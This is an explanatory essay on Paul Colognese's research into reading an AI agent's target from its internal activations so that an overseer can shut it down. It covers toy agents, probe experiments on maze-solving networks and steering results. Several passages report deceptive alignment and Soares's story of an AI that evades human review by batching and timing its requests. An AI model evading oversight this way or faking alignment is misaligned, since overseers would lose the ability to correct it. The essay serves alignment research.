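# Paul Colognese's agenda for reading an AI agent's target from its internals

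## Why an overseer would look inside an agent for its target

On 20 October 2023, the researcher Paul Colognese published *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, a website for work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want). He argues that any agent that reliably steers the world toward an outcome must contain information about that outcome, because otherwise it could not tell which actions lead there. An overseer that could find and read this information might learn the agent's target in time to stop the agent.

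The proposal belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Engineers train a network rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They choose a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the network scores well. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. When the network receives an input, such as a picture of a maze, it uses the weights to compute intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer until it produces an output. Anyone who has the network can print out every weight and activation, but they will learn almost nothing from reading the numbers.

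A probe, one of the simpler tools for reading a network's internals, is a small model trained to predict a fact from a layer's activations. To check whether a maze-solving network tracks an object's position, a researcher runs it on many mazes, records the activations and the object's true position, trains the probe to predict the position from the activations, and tests the probe on new mazes. *High-level interpretability*, a research agenda that Colognese wrote with Arun Jose, describes probes as "blunt instruments" that may pick up spurious correlations. Even when a high score doesn't depend on such correlations, it doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

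### What behaviour leaves open

Reading a system's activations takes much more work than watching what it does. The case for doing it starts from the distinction between the objective a network is trained on and the objective it may itself pursue. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is a search over possible weights, and the network it produces may run a search of its own. Nobody writes down the network's objective. It is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, so it need not match the objective the programmers gave the training procedure. Inner alignment is the problem of making these two objectives match, and outer alignment is the problem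 of making the training objective match what the programmers wanted.

Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which, roughly speaking, selects organisms for spreading their genes. Evolution produced human brains, which plan toward their own aims. People who decide not to have children do badly by evolution's standard but may be achieving those aims quite well.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skill in a new situation but applies it to the wrong aim. The standard example in Colognese's work is a network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still navigates well, but it ignores the cheese and goes to the top right fairly consistently, without backtracking. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" called for exactly the same moves in every training maze, so nobody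 could have told during training, from the reward or the mouse's behaviour, which one the network had learned.

In this case a better behavioural test would have worked, if somebody had thought to move the cheese. More generally, Colognese recommends that an overseer search for inputs on which systems with different aims would act differently. Even a thorough search may fail under deceptive alignment, in which, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, a sufficiently capable misaligned system learns to behave as if it were aligned. If the system can recognise that it is in training, and good behaviour there serves its own aim, it will behave as the tester hopes in every test it recognises. Colognese concludes that in the worst case an overseer should treat the evidence from behaviour as corrupted.

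That argument concerns the worst case, and behaviour can still be useful evidence in ordinary cases. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that no existing system contained a dangerous optimiser of this sort and that nobody knew whether future systems would. But the argument does show that any amount of good behaviour is compatible with more than one aim, and that this evidence is weakest for the systems an overseer most needs to be sure about.

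### The agent and the overseer

The October post turns this into a simple model with two parties. The agent has sensors, which take in observations of its environment, and actuators, which produce actions that change it. The agent is potentially dangerous because it robustly selects actions that steer the environment toward a set of target states. Colognese uses "action-selection mechanism" for whatever process inside the agent selects these actions, whether a search through plans, a rule of thumb or some mixture. He often also assumes that the agent has a world model, an internal representation of its environment with which it can simulate the result of a plan before carrying it out. He reasons that an agent would need one to act competently in a complex environment over a long time, and that only agents this capable could do the kind of damage he has in mind.

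The overseer monitors the agent during training and deployment. It has its own preferences about how the world should turn out, and one can think of it as a special kind of agent. It knows the agent's architecture in advance, such as how the network's layers connect, and has access to the agent's past and current observations and actions. If the agent is a neural network, the overseer can also read its weights and activations. The overseer can intervene by shutting the agent down or training it further.

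To use these advantages, the overseer must detect the agent's target, interpret it, and judge the outcome by its own preferences. It must do all this before the agent achieves the target, or it will be too late to stop a harmful plan. Colognese doesn't estimate how much time the overseer would have, but this must vary greatly between a mouse two squares from its cheese and a system some weeks into a long project.

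The model also changes the role of the distinction between inner and outer alignment, which Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has criticised as a way of dividing up the work. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice of his essay from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he objects to the common strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function (the formula that training minimises), training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner holds that each step introduces a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Colognese frames his work as an attack on inner alignment, but his overseer does not have to follow this strategy. It compares the agent's target directly with the overseer's own preferences, so the loss function could be quite crude. The overseer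 still faces the outer problem when it has to judge correctly a target it has found, which Colognese acknowledges in a footnote and sets aside.

### The idealised argument

Colognese had already asked in the spring of 2023 how far such an overseer would get with perfect tools. His post on the question, *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, came mainly out of his time at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, where Evan Hubinger mentored him. He deliberately sets practical difficulties aside and uses "objective" in its intuitive sense, without defining it.

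Colognese's argument concerns what he calls optimising systems. He starts from the intuition that some outcomes, such as a new factory or a successful business, are so specific that a system will need planning or problem-solving to reach them. Such a system must first have an internal objective that corresponds to the outcome. The objective causes the outcome, in the sense that the outcome would not occur without it, so the objective exists for some time before the outcome does. Colognese assumes that the same holds for outcomes in which the overseer loses control, so that a system would not successfully deceive its overseer, or make itself impossible to switch off, without an objective to do so.

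Colognese calls an objective irreversibly bad if it leads to an existential catastrophe, to deception or to the loss of the off-switch. An aligned system pursues good objectives, "rarely" pursues bad ones, and never successfully pursues an irreversibly bad one. He allows for bad but reversible objectives because an overseer may need to see some of them to train against them.

To rule out the irreversible cases, according to Colognese, the overseer needs these capabilities:

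- Detection: it can find every objective of every system that training produces, including objectives that form in deployment, before the corresponding outcome occurs.
- Evaluation: it can tell whether a system that pursues those objectives will bring about good, bad or irreversibly bad outcomes.
- Control: it can shut down any of these systems, and can do so in time.

In Colognese's proof, a system forms an irreversibly bad objective. The objective precedes the outcome, so the overseer finds it, sees what it would lead to and shuts the system down. One objection is that the system could disable the off-switch first. But by assumption it would need an objective of doing so, which is itself irreversibly bad, and the overseer would have caught that too. Another objection is that a capable deceiver might make its internal representations unreadable to any interpretability tool. Colognese similarly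 answers that the overseer must find the objective to deceive before the system does so.

The overseer also needs to get systems that do something useful. For this, it needs either the ability to write objectives into a system and delete the ones it finds there, or enough selection pressure in training to favour systems with good objectives. In both cases it has to keep watching after release, because objectives can change. A system may pick up new ones from its environment as means to those it already has. Colognese allows the overseer to stop watching only if it can verify in advance which objectives a system will pursue later.

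The argument fails if the overseer misses a single objective, or if one takes effect faster than the overseer can react. It also covers only harm that a system aims at. If a system could disable its off-switch by accident while pursuing something innocuous, there would be no harmful objective to find, and Colognese grants that solving alignment as he states it would not prevent every bad outcome from AI. He also doubts that his assumptions hold exactly as stated. He offers a weaker version in which the overseer can detect all objectives but evaluate only some, and shuts down any system that begins to pursue one it cannot evaluate. This version requires less evaluation, but the overseer must still detect every objective.

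A commenter wrote that the post felt like "building a castle in the air". The commenter said it spent much of its length assuming useful abilities, and would have preferred to see those abilities broken into smaller pieces, which could show that an assumption was too hard to meet or made no sense. Colognese replied that he had meant to lay down the framing for more concrete work. He also agreed in part, saying that the post did feel "a bit empty" and that he could have spent the effort better elsewhere.

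The reader had a point, because it is close to a truism that an overseer will stay in charge if it sees every aim in advance, judges each correctly and has a working off-switch. The exercise is useful because it shows how much depends on detection, which Colognese worked on next.

### From plain text to network internals

Another commenter had suggested that in a large language model (LLM) the objective might be tangled up with everything else in a "spaghetti ball", and recommended architectures that keep the world model separate. Colognese's next post covered systems that already separate some of their parts by design. AutoGPT, released in 2023, is a program that wraps an LLM in ordinary code, calls it repeatedly, stores its outputs and connects it to tools. The calls pass information to one another in plain text. Colognese reasoned that if no single call can successfully pursue an objective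 alone, the objective has to be passed between calls, because a system acting in the world needs feedback and must keep track of what it is trying to do. A human or another LLM could read the messages.

Colognese saw two ways this could fail. First, developers who optimise the whole system for performance may push it toward efficient messages that no human can read. GPT-4 already seemed able to compress and decompress its own prompts. Second, a call might hide its objective on purpose. Colognese thought this was harder than it sounds, since the deceptive call would have to write a prompt that triggers the same deception in the next call without arousing suspicion. The efficiency problem worried him more, because he expected that such systems would need this optimisation to stay competitive. If he was right, an overseer can rely on reading plain text only temporarily.

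On 29 September 2023 Colognese published *High-level interpretability*, which turns to objectives inside the network and reports experiments on maze-solving mice. The October post followed three weeks later and briefly restated the central idea. *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* appeared on 22 February 2024. Colognese warned at the top that its quality was low, but he posted the draft because people had found its examples helpful in conversation. Two posts followed on detecting hidden cognition, which is computation whose results an observer could not have predicted from behaviour.

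### What a working detector would be good for

The most direct use, described in the October post, is for the overseer to see a bad target and intervene before the agent takes dangerous actions. The September agenda adds that a detector could supply a training signal. The overseer could reward a system for having objectives that the overseer approves of, rather than only for what it does. Colognese's spring argument about behaviour raises a difficulty that also applies here. Training selects for systems that look good to the overseer. If the overseer relies on a detector, training will select for systems that the detector rates as good, and whether they are good depends on how hard the detector is to fool.

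A more ambitious use is to change the objective directly. John Wentworth's proposal, "retargeting the search", assumes that a capable system contains a general-purpose search module which takes its current objective as an input. An overseer who finds that input can monitor the objective and also replace it. This would solve much of inner alignment, but only for systems built the way Wentworth supposes. It would also give the overseer a good deal of power. When a reader of *High-level interpretability* asked about policy, Colognese answered that ideal detection would let an overseer instil whatever objectives it liked, so governments would have to regulate which objectives were allowed and would need access to the detector's results.

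An overseer might also find the objective but be unable to interpret it. In that case, Colognese suggests watching the objective for changes. If a system has been pursuing a good outcome and the information in its objective suddenly shifts, the overseer can shut the system down and investigate.

This last use may matter most when an agent might be deceptive, because probes have trouble with deceptive agents. A probe learns from examples with known answers, and in *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* the known answer is the outcome that the agent produces. Colognese concedes that this will not work on an agent that is already deceptive, since the probe would learn the objective that the agent pursues as a means and miss the objective it serves. But if the agent used the same action-selection mechanism to pursue its real aim, the contents of that mechanism would change when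 it switched, and an overseer monitoring the mechanism might notice.

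## What internal target information is, and whether every agent must have it

In the October post, Colognese defines internal target information as information about the target outcome that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to distinguish actions that lead to the target from actions that don't. The mechanism must use the information for it to count, so if a maze-solving network has information about where a red gem is, but that information never affects its moves, it is not part of the network's target information.

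In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose had already defined an internal objective as the criterion by which the mechanism selects actions. A chess engine's criterion, for example, is the evaluation function that scores positions as the engine searches through possible moves. A criterion is more than information because it also determines what the mechanism does with that information. An agent that seeks a star and an agent that flees it both need the star's position, so an overseer who finds only the coordinates can't tell whether the agent will seek the star or flee it. In practice, the two definitions are closer than this difference suggests. The September post uses "information" broadly enough to include evaluation functions, and Colognese uses the two terms as synonyms in his notes of February 2024.

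The criterion will usually depend on facts the agent picks up as it runs, such as where the cheese is in the current maze. It also depends on standing information, such as what cheese looks like, which the agent needs to recognize the cheese. Colognese and Jose expect the standing information to be harder to detect because its role is much less conspicuous while the agent navigates.

### The argument in steps

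Colognese gives the argument for internal target information in a few sentences of prose. Its steps are:

1. The agent reliably brings about its target outcome.
2. To do this, its action-selection mechanism must separate actions that lead to the target from actions that do not.
3. The mechanism can separate them only by using information about the target.
4. It uses this information to choose its actions, so the information is inside the agent before the outcome occurs.
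5. An overseer with access to the agent's internals could therefore, in principle, read the target before the agent reaches it.

The February notes work through two toy agents, which Colognese analysed on paper and did not build.

### A thermostat set to 20 degrees

The first toy agent reads the room's temperature, T, and turns on either the radiator or the air conditioning. It is a small neural network with one input, two hidden units and two outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant (the bias), and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. For a target of 20 degrees, the hidden units compute:

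h1 = ReLU(20 − T)

h2 = ReLU(T − 20)

The network passes h1 to the radiator's output and h2 to the air conditioning's output, each with a weight of 1. The device with the larger output comes on, or the radiator if the outputs are equal. At 17 degrees, h1 is 3 and h2 is 0, so the radiator comes on. At 23 degrees, h1 is 0 and h2 is 3, so the air conditioning comes on.

The target is easy to find in this network because the two biases are 20 and −20. If someone doubles the input weights and the biases and halves the output weights, the thermostat behaves exactly as before. At 17 degrees, for example, the first unit now computes ReLU(40 − 2T) = 6, and the halved output weight turns this back into 3. But the biases are now 40 and −40, so an overseer who took the bias for the target would think the thermostat was aiming for 40 degrees. To get 20, the overseer would have to divide the bias by the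 size of the input weight, which is now 2.

Colognese's notes allow this rescaling with any non-zero factor, but only a positive factor leaves the output values unchanged, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. Applying a negative factor to both units changes the output values, although this network happens to select the same output.

Colognese concludes that it may be better to think of the target information as encoded in the function from the temperature reading to the outputs, rather than as a number stored in one place. Subtracting 2 from the reading before it reaches the hidden units would make the thermostat keep the room at 22 degrees, even with every weight unchanged. A more flexible thermostat could take the desired temperature as a second input. The target information would then be in an activation, and the weights alone would not reveal it.

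### A planner that wants the star

The other toy agent moves a mouse through a maze that contains a yellow star and a red gem. It considers every sequence of moves up to some maximum length and uses its world model to predict where each sequence would leave the mouse. An evaluation function scores each predicted outcome, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest score. The function is:

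V = −(|mx − sx| + |my − sy|)

The mouse is at (mx, my) and the star is at (sx, sy), so V is minus the number of squares between them, counted horizontally and vertically. V doesn't account for walls, but this doesn't matter as long as the agent considers plans long enough to reach the star. The function also takes the gem's coordinates as input but gives them zero weight.

If the star is at (7,7) and the gem is at (2,5), a plan that leaves the mouse at (3,4) scores −(4 + 3) = −7. A plan that ends on the star scores 0, the highest possible score.

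No single weight or activation in this agent represents the target, but an overseer who has isolated the evaluation function can search for its highest-scoring input. With the star and the gem fixed, the best position for the mouse is (7,7). This doesn't show whether the target is the star or that particular square, so the overseer changes the star's coordinates to (1,2) and searches again. The best position is now (1,2), and changing the gem's coordinates makes no difference. The overseer has learned that the agent's target is the star before the mouse has moved.

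To do this, the overseer must find the part of the network that does the evaluation, recognise its outputs as scores for states of the world, and be able to set its inputs. Colognese thinks finding and recognising the evaluation function would be hardest.

The overseer could also retarget the agent by swapping the weights on the star's coordinates with those on the gem's. V then measures the distance from the mouse to the gem. The world model still predicts correctly where each plan leads, but the agent now goes to the gem. Colognese describes a similar intervention, but in his notes he names the weights of the mouse and the gem, apparently by mistake. Swapping those weights would make V measure the distance from the gem to the star. No plan moves either object, so every plan would get the same score and the agent would be indifferent between them.

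| Where the plan leaves the mouse | Original V | Star and gem weights swapped | Mouse and gem weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,4) | −7 | −2 | −7 |
| (7,7), the star | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| (2,5), the gem | −7 | 0 | −7 |

### Reflexes and lookup tables

The argument starts from an agent that reliably reaches its target, but reliability alone doesn't require target information. A ball dropped into a bowl reliably ends up at the bottom, and nothing in the ball selects actions. The argument works only if the agent faces varied situations that call for different actions, which is presumably why Colognese says that an agent "robustly" selects actions that steer toward its target.

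Even then, the information may not take a form that an overseer would recognise. Suppose a table replaces the thermostat's network and lists an action for every temperature, such as turning on the radiator at 17 degrees and the air conditioning at 23. No single entry contains the target, but an overseer could work it out from the temperature at which the action changes. Similarly, an agent made of many separate reflexes could have its target information spread across its whole policy, which is its complete rule for choosing an action in each situation.

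This preserves the claim that every agent has target information but makes it much weaker. If the whole policy counts as the information, finding it is no different from having a copy of the agent. The overseer could read the target only by working out what the agent would do in a great many situations, which amounts to behavioural testing.

Colognese and Jose's reply concerns which agents are likely, not all agents. They expect rich environments to push agents toward explicit optimisation and toward abstractions, which are useful because they compress information. In the planner's case, a 10-by-10 grid allows 10,000 placements of the mouse and the star, and a million once the gem is included, even without walls. A table needs an entry for each placement, while the evaluation function fits on one line. Colognese and Jose expect an objective to have more structure in agents that plan like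 this, and so to be easier to detect. They also admit that "criterion" and "action-selection mechanism" are fuzzy concepts that may apply to agents to different degrees.

### What general agents must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that supports part of this expectation. They asked whether an agent can become general without learning how its environment works. Rodney Brooks had proposed that intelligent behaviour would not require an internal model, because the world is its own best model.

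The theorem concerns environments with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal as an input and chooses actions to achieve it. A simple goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues chain such goals into sequences of up to n sub-goals and join sequences with "or". They count an agent as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate relative to an optimal agent.

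Given such an agent, with n greater than 1, they prove that its policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, take a transition that happens half the time and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If the agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals, the error in the estimate of the transition's probability is at most about 0.11. With 501 sub-goals, it is at most about 0.03. The extraction procedure repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals. A competent agent tends to choose the one that is more likely to succeed, so its choices reveal the probabilities.

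Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

This is good evidence for Colognese's assumption that capable agents will have world models, provided that the agents can achieve many different goals over many steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not learn the transition probabilities at all. Their main proof covers agents that observe the whole state of the environment and act deterministically. The 2026 follow-up *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability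 and Stochasticity* extends the claim beyond these conditions. The original theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan.

The proof also doesn't show that the agent contains a target. The goal comes from outside the agent, which uses the same world model to pursue whichever goal it receives. The proof depends on giving the agent different goals, so it doesn't cover an agent trained to pursue a single goal.

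Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model, and their own procedure derives the world model from a policy and a goal. An overseer who wants to know an agent's target therefore faces a version of inverse reinforcement learning, but can also inspect the agent's internals. A world model would help the overseer interpret an evaluation function in terms of the variables it receives. But the overseer would have to tell the world model and the evaluation function apart, and Colognese and Jose concede that the properties they propose for objectives can't yet distinguish objectives from world-model information that the agent also uses to choose actions.

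### From existing to being readable

Even if the information must exist before the outcome, an overseer might not be able to find or understand it. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), a post about detecting AI systems that plan to deceive people, points out that we describe agents in terms of beliefs, desires and goals, while interpretability describes the computations inside a network. Nobody has a general account of how these two levels relate.

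In the convenient case, one internal variable corresponds to one such state. Some language models, for example, have a "refusal direction", a pattern in their activations that reliably makes them refuse a request. In other cases, a network may represent the same thing in several overlapping ways. The hardest case is a state that belongs only to the system as a whole. When a chess program searches through possible moves, its preference for one move results from the whole search, and an observer may not be able to read that preference from any single fact about the algorithm. The post borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's analogy of a visitor who sees the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

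A commenter objected that even a state of this kind has some implementation in the network, and that narrowing it down to half the network would be better than nothing. The commenter also thought researchers could make progress on particular states without a general theory. One of the post's two authors replied that simple correspondences may well exist for some states, but that assuming one for every state that matters to safety would be a mistake.

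The planner example can't settle this disagreement, because its designers chose to make its evaluation function a separate module. Colognese expects the target information of an arbitrary neural network to be extremely hard to detect and interpret. He says his agenda aims either to find methods for doing so or to show that the task is too difficult.

### Several targets at once

The same behaviour often fits several descriptions of an agent's target, but the argument is also worded as if there were always exactly one. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, and it also keeps its own temperature reading at 20. If someone puts a hot lamp next to the sensor, the network will keep the reading near 20 while the room gets cold. Nothing inside the network refers to the room. Looking inside the planner did resolve an ambiguity, because the overseer could tell "go to the star" from "go to (7,7)".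 So internals can sometimes show which target an agent has when its behaviour doesn't, but only if the agent's own variables distinguish between the candidates.

An agent may also have several objectives. Suppose the planner's evaluation function adds the mouse's distance from the star to its distance from the gem, then negates the total. With the star at (7,7) and the gem at (2,5), every square in the rectangle between them scores −7, the highest possible score. The agent could stop anywhere in that rectangle. An overseer who found only the part of the function that deals with the star would predict the wrong outcome.

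Objectives may also change while the agent runs. The February notes describe a hypothetical evaluation function whose weights depend on an outside variable, so that the agent pursues cheese in some circumstances and the gem in others. Colognese suggests that this variable might count as target information too. His definition can therefore cover agents with several or changing objectives, but the overseer's task becomes harder because it includes finding all the objectives, learning how they combine, and monitoring whatever switches between them.

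### Deep deception

A further objection is that even if the agent has a target and the overseer can read it, this is not enough to prevent harm. Colognese's spring argument assumed that a system would not successfully deceive its overseer without an objective to do so. The alignment researcher Nate Soares had already given a reason to doubt this in *Deep Deceptiveness* (March 2023), where he argues that deception is not a simple property of an AI's thoughts. If deceiving the operators would help the AI achieve its aims, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at exploiting useful facts may exploit this one without ever representing it as deception.

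Soares illustrates this with a deliberately fanciful story. An AI sends experiments to a biology lab, and training has blocked it from thinking about how to deceive people. It notices that long instructions cause delays. Human operators are reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about this without triggering the block. So it applies a general problem-solving method and translates the situation into an abstract graph, in which some nodes represent operators and some numbers represent how carefully they tend to check. It searches the graph for a way around the delay and finds that it should send a dozen or so small requests first, then submit the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has evaded human review, although each method it used is harmless and useful elsewhere.

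The argument for internal target information still holds in this example, because the AI has a target, which is to get its experiments done without delay. But an overseer who read that target would find nothing wrong with it.

Jose (2023), in *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, describes a case of deception that involves no thinking. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the simulated organisms he was studying replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and resume afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they began to speed up at random, so some of them passed. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in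 real time, any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. Searching the organisms for deceptive plans would not have helped, because the behaviour had evolved without any plan.

Ofria's solution acted on the outcome he wanted to prevent. Jose doesn't find this reassuring for AI, because an overseer might notice a dangerous outcome only when it is too late to stop it. He proposes that overseers steer the system toward a specific good objective, which would include not deceiving people, instead of merely trying to exclude bad ones. The AI would then have a reason to check its own plans for deceptive side effects, though whether it caught them would depend on its abilities.

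Soares thinks developers could avoid this problem in two ways. They could build an AI for which deception really wouldn't serve any of its local goals, or they could ensure that it never combines its methods in a way that exploits the benefits of deception. He thinks the second is possible but would require a far deeper understanding of the AI's mind than he believes most people expect. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, asked why an AI whose deceptive thoughts were blocked would turn to an abstract graph rather than to something far more mundane. His question makes Soares's story less plausible, but a more mundane route around the block would support Soares's argument just as well.

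Jose's reply is reasonable, but it requires more of interpretability than the October post does. Colognese's overseer only needs to read an objective and intervene if it is bad. Under Jose's proposal, the overseer must install a precisely specified objective and keep it in force, which Jose expects to be very difficult.

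## The search for the target in maze-solving networks

Colognese and Jose tried out their ideas on networks that move a mouse through mazes. They didn't know which of a network's many activations belonged to its objective, so they needed some way to narrow the search. *High-level interpretability* proposes that an overseer look for structures with two properties:

- They contain variables that track features of the input related to the target.
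- The agent's action-selection mechanism uses them.

The variables hold what the post calls runtime information, such as the cheese's current location. Colognese and Jose think an overseer could learn a lot from them without finding the agent's fixed information about what cheese is. A network has to recognise the cheese before it can locate it, so any variable that tracks the cheese's location across mazes already depends on the fixed information.

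### Three networks and two kinds of probe

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and range from 3x3 to 25x25 squares. The network sees a picture of the whole maze. Colognese and Jose sometimes added a red gem or a yellow star. They compared three networks with the same architecture:

- The cheese network had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 15x15 squares at the top right. It reaches the cheese fairly consistently, even in larger mazes.
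- The top-right network, the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, had trained with the cheese always in the corner square.
- The untrained network has random weights.

These networks are convolutional, meaning each layer applies the same small calculation at every position of a grid. A layer's activations form a stack of grids, called channels, that roughly line up with the picture of the maze.

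For each layer they tested, Colognese and Jose typically ran a network on 1,500 pictures and trained two kinds of linear probe on its activations. A full-image probe takes the activations from the whole grid and predicts a coordinate, such as how far to the right the cheese is. Its score appears to be the coefficient of determination, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A convolutional probe takes the activations at one grid position at a time and predicts whether the object is there. Its score is its average accuracy, with a baseline of 0.5.

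Colognese and Jose had no way to find the action-selection mechanism, so they couldn't check whether it used the information the probes found. They guessed from the architecture that the early layers mostly process the picture and that the objective was more likely to be in the middle or later layers.

### What the probes found

Colognese and Jose predicted that probes would find the cheese more easily in the later layers of the cheese network than in those of the other two networks, which don't need its location to choose their moves. The scores matched this prediction in the middle and later layers. Convolutional probes did best in the early and middle layers. They explain that early layers seem to pick out rough paths, middle layers locate objects, and later layers represent something more like "go left".

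Convolutional probes also beat the baseline at locating the cheese in the untrained network. They can do this because random layers preserve some of the picture and shortcuts in the architecture (residual connections) carry earlier activations forward.

The other experiment put a cheese and a red gem at random places in the maze and tested in detail only the predictions about the cheese network. Colognese and Jose expected probes to score high for the cheese and the mouse, whose locations the network needs, and low for the gem. This prediction also held in the middle and later layers. The gem's low score does not seem to be explained by how hard it was to find in the input picture. Probes found the gem harder to locate there than the cheese, but the mouse was harder still, and they located it easily in the later layers. The cheese network seemed to represent the gem's location about as much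 as the untrained network did.

Colognese and Jose then used this to build a demonstration detector. They let the network make one move, recorded the picture and the activations, reset the maze, and repeated this 1,500 times. They trained probes to detect the objects' locations and compared the probes' scores in the layers where they expected the network to select its action. The overseer would shut the network down if the gem scored higher than the cheese. The cheese scored higher, so the overseer let the network run. The method also worked "somewhat" with a yellow star in place of the gem.

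The post reports these results as plots, without tables of scores or statistical tests. It describes the experiments as initial exploration rather than rigorous analysis.

### What the detector could not tell

The detector needs a list of candidate targets chosen in advance, such as the cheese and the gem. Colognese and Jose expect that choosing the right candidates will be a serious difficulty when the AI acts in the real world. The detector also can't distinguish "reach the cheese" from "avoid the cheese".

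The method fails altogether on the top-right network. Colognese and Jose probed for the location of the top-right corner and found it encoded in all three networks, including the untrained one. A high score for the corner therefore can't be used to tell which network is heading there.

The mouse's own location also scored high in the cheese network, even though it isn't the target, because the network needs it to navigate. The gem is a weak test of whether the network drops information about objects it doesn't pursue, because the network had trained on mazes with cheese and may never have learned to recognise a gem. A better comparison would have been an object that the network had learned to recognise but not to pursue.

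The main limitation of the experiments is that they included no causal test. Colognese and Jose didn't change the activations that tracked the cheese to see whether the mouse changed course.

### What a probe measures

Colognese and Jose originally treated a probe's score as a stand-in for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Nora Belrose, another researcher, pointed out in a comment that this was wrong because of the data processing inequality. The network computes its activations from the input, so for any feature X, such as the cheese's location:

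I(X; activations) ≤ I(X; input)

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 64 squares. Its location is then 6 bits of information, and the picture contains all 6. No layer can contain more information about the location, however well the network has learned to find cheese. A network that scrambled the picture reversibly would also preserve all 6 bits, but a linear probe on the scrambled picture might do no better than chance.

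Belrose said that probing measures "usable" information, which is information that a model of the probe's type can extract. Usable information can increase from layer to layer, because a network can turn a pattern of pixels into a variable that a simple probe can read. With this correction, the comparison between networks still stands, but it shows that the cheese network makes the cheese's location easier to extract. A different type of probe might rank the networks differently. Colognese added the comment to the post and said he was still looking for the right notion to replace mutual information.

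The correction also makes it important to compare a probe on a network's activations with a similar probe on the raw input. If both do equally well, the probe on the activations gives no evidence that the network has computed anything.

### Steering the mouse

Alex Turner and his collaborators had already been studying the same family of networks, and they ran the missing causal test. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied a network trained with the cheese in the top-right 5x5 squares. In new mazes, this network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

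The researchers looked at a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16x16 activations, and found by eye that 11 channels tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze and checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, though they seem to carry some other information.

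The team could also redirect the mouse by editing the network's activations. When they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a chosen square, so that long paths wouldn't score lower merely for being long. In 13x13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

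Another intervention used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the mouse much less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner had an effect only when researchers added it.

This is much stronger evidence of target information than the September probes provide, because changing the information changed where the mouse went. But finding the cheese's location in the network doesn't reveal whether the mouse will go there. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. An overseer would therefore also need to know how the situation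 determines the goal.

Colognese and Jose acknowledged that their work was very similar. They thought the hard part of steering was identifying the right structure, and they hoped probes guided by a theory of objectives could eventually do this automatically.

### Looking for the objective in the weights

Jose had earlier tried a method that needs no list of candidate targets. *Trying to isolate objectives* describes training a network on one reward until it understands its environment well, then training it on a different reward. If the network already knows the environment, one might expect the second round to change mainly its objective. The difference between the weights before and after that round would then show where the objective is.

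This failed. The method assumes that the network works out what to do afresh from its knowledge and its objective, but training can also change learned habits of action directly. Jose then tried subtracting the change from the original weights. If M_A is the network before the second round and M_B the network after it, this gives:

M_A − (M_B − M_A) = 2M_A − M_B

Jose hoped the resulting network would try to minimise the second reward. It performed terribly, and after some retraining to restore its abilities, it showed no tendency to minimise that reward. He concluded that he had wrongly assumed that reversing a change in the weights would reverse the objective. He suggested retraining copies of the network on many unrelated rewards and averaging the changes, so that the irrelevant changes might cancel out.

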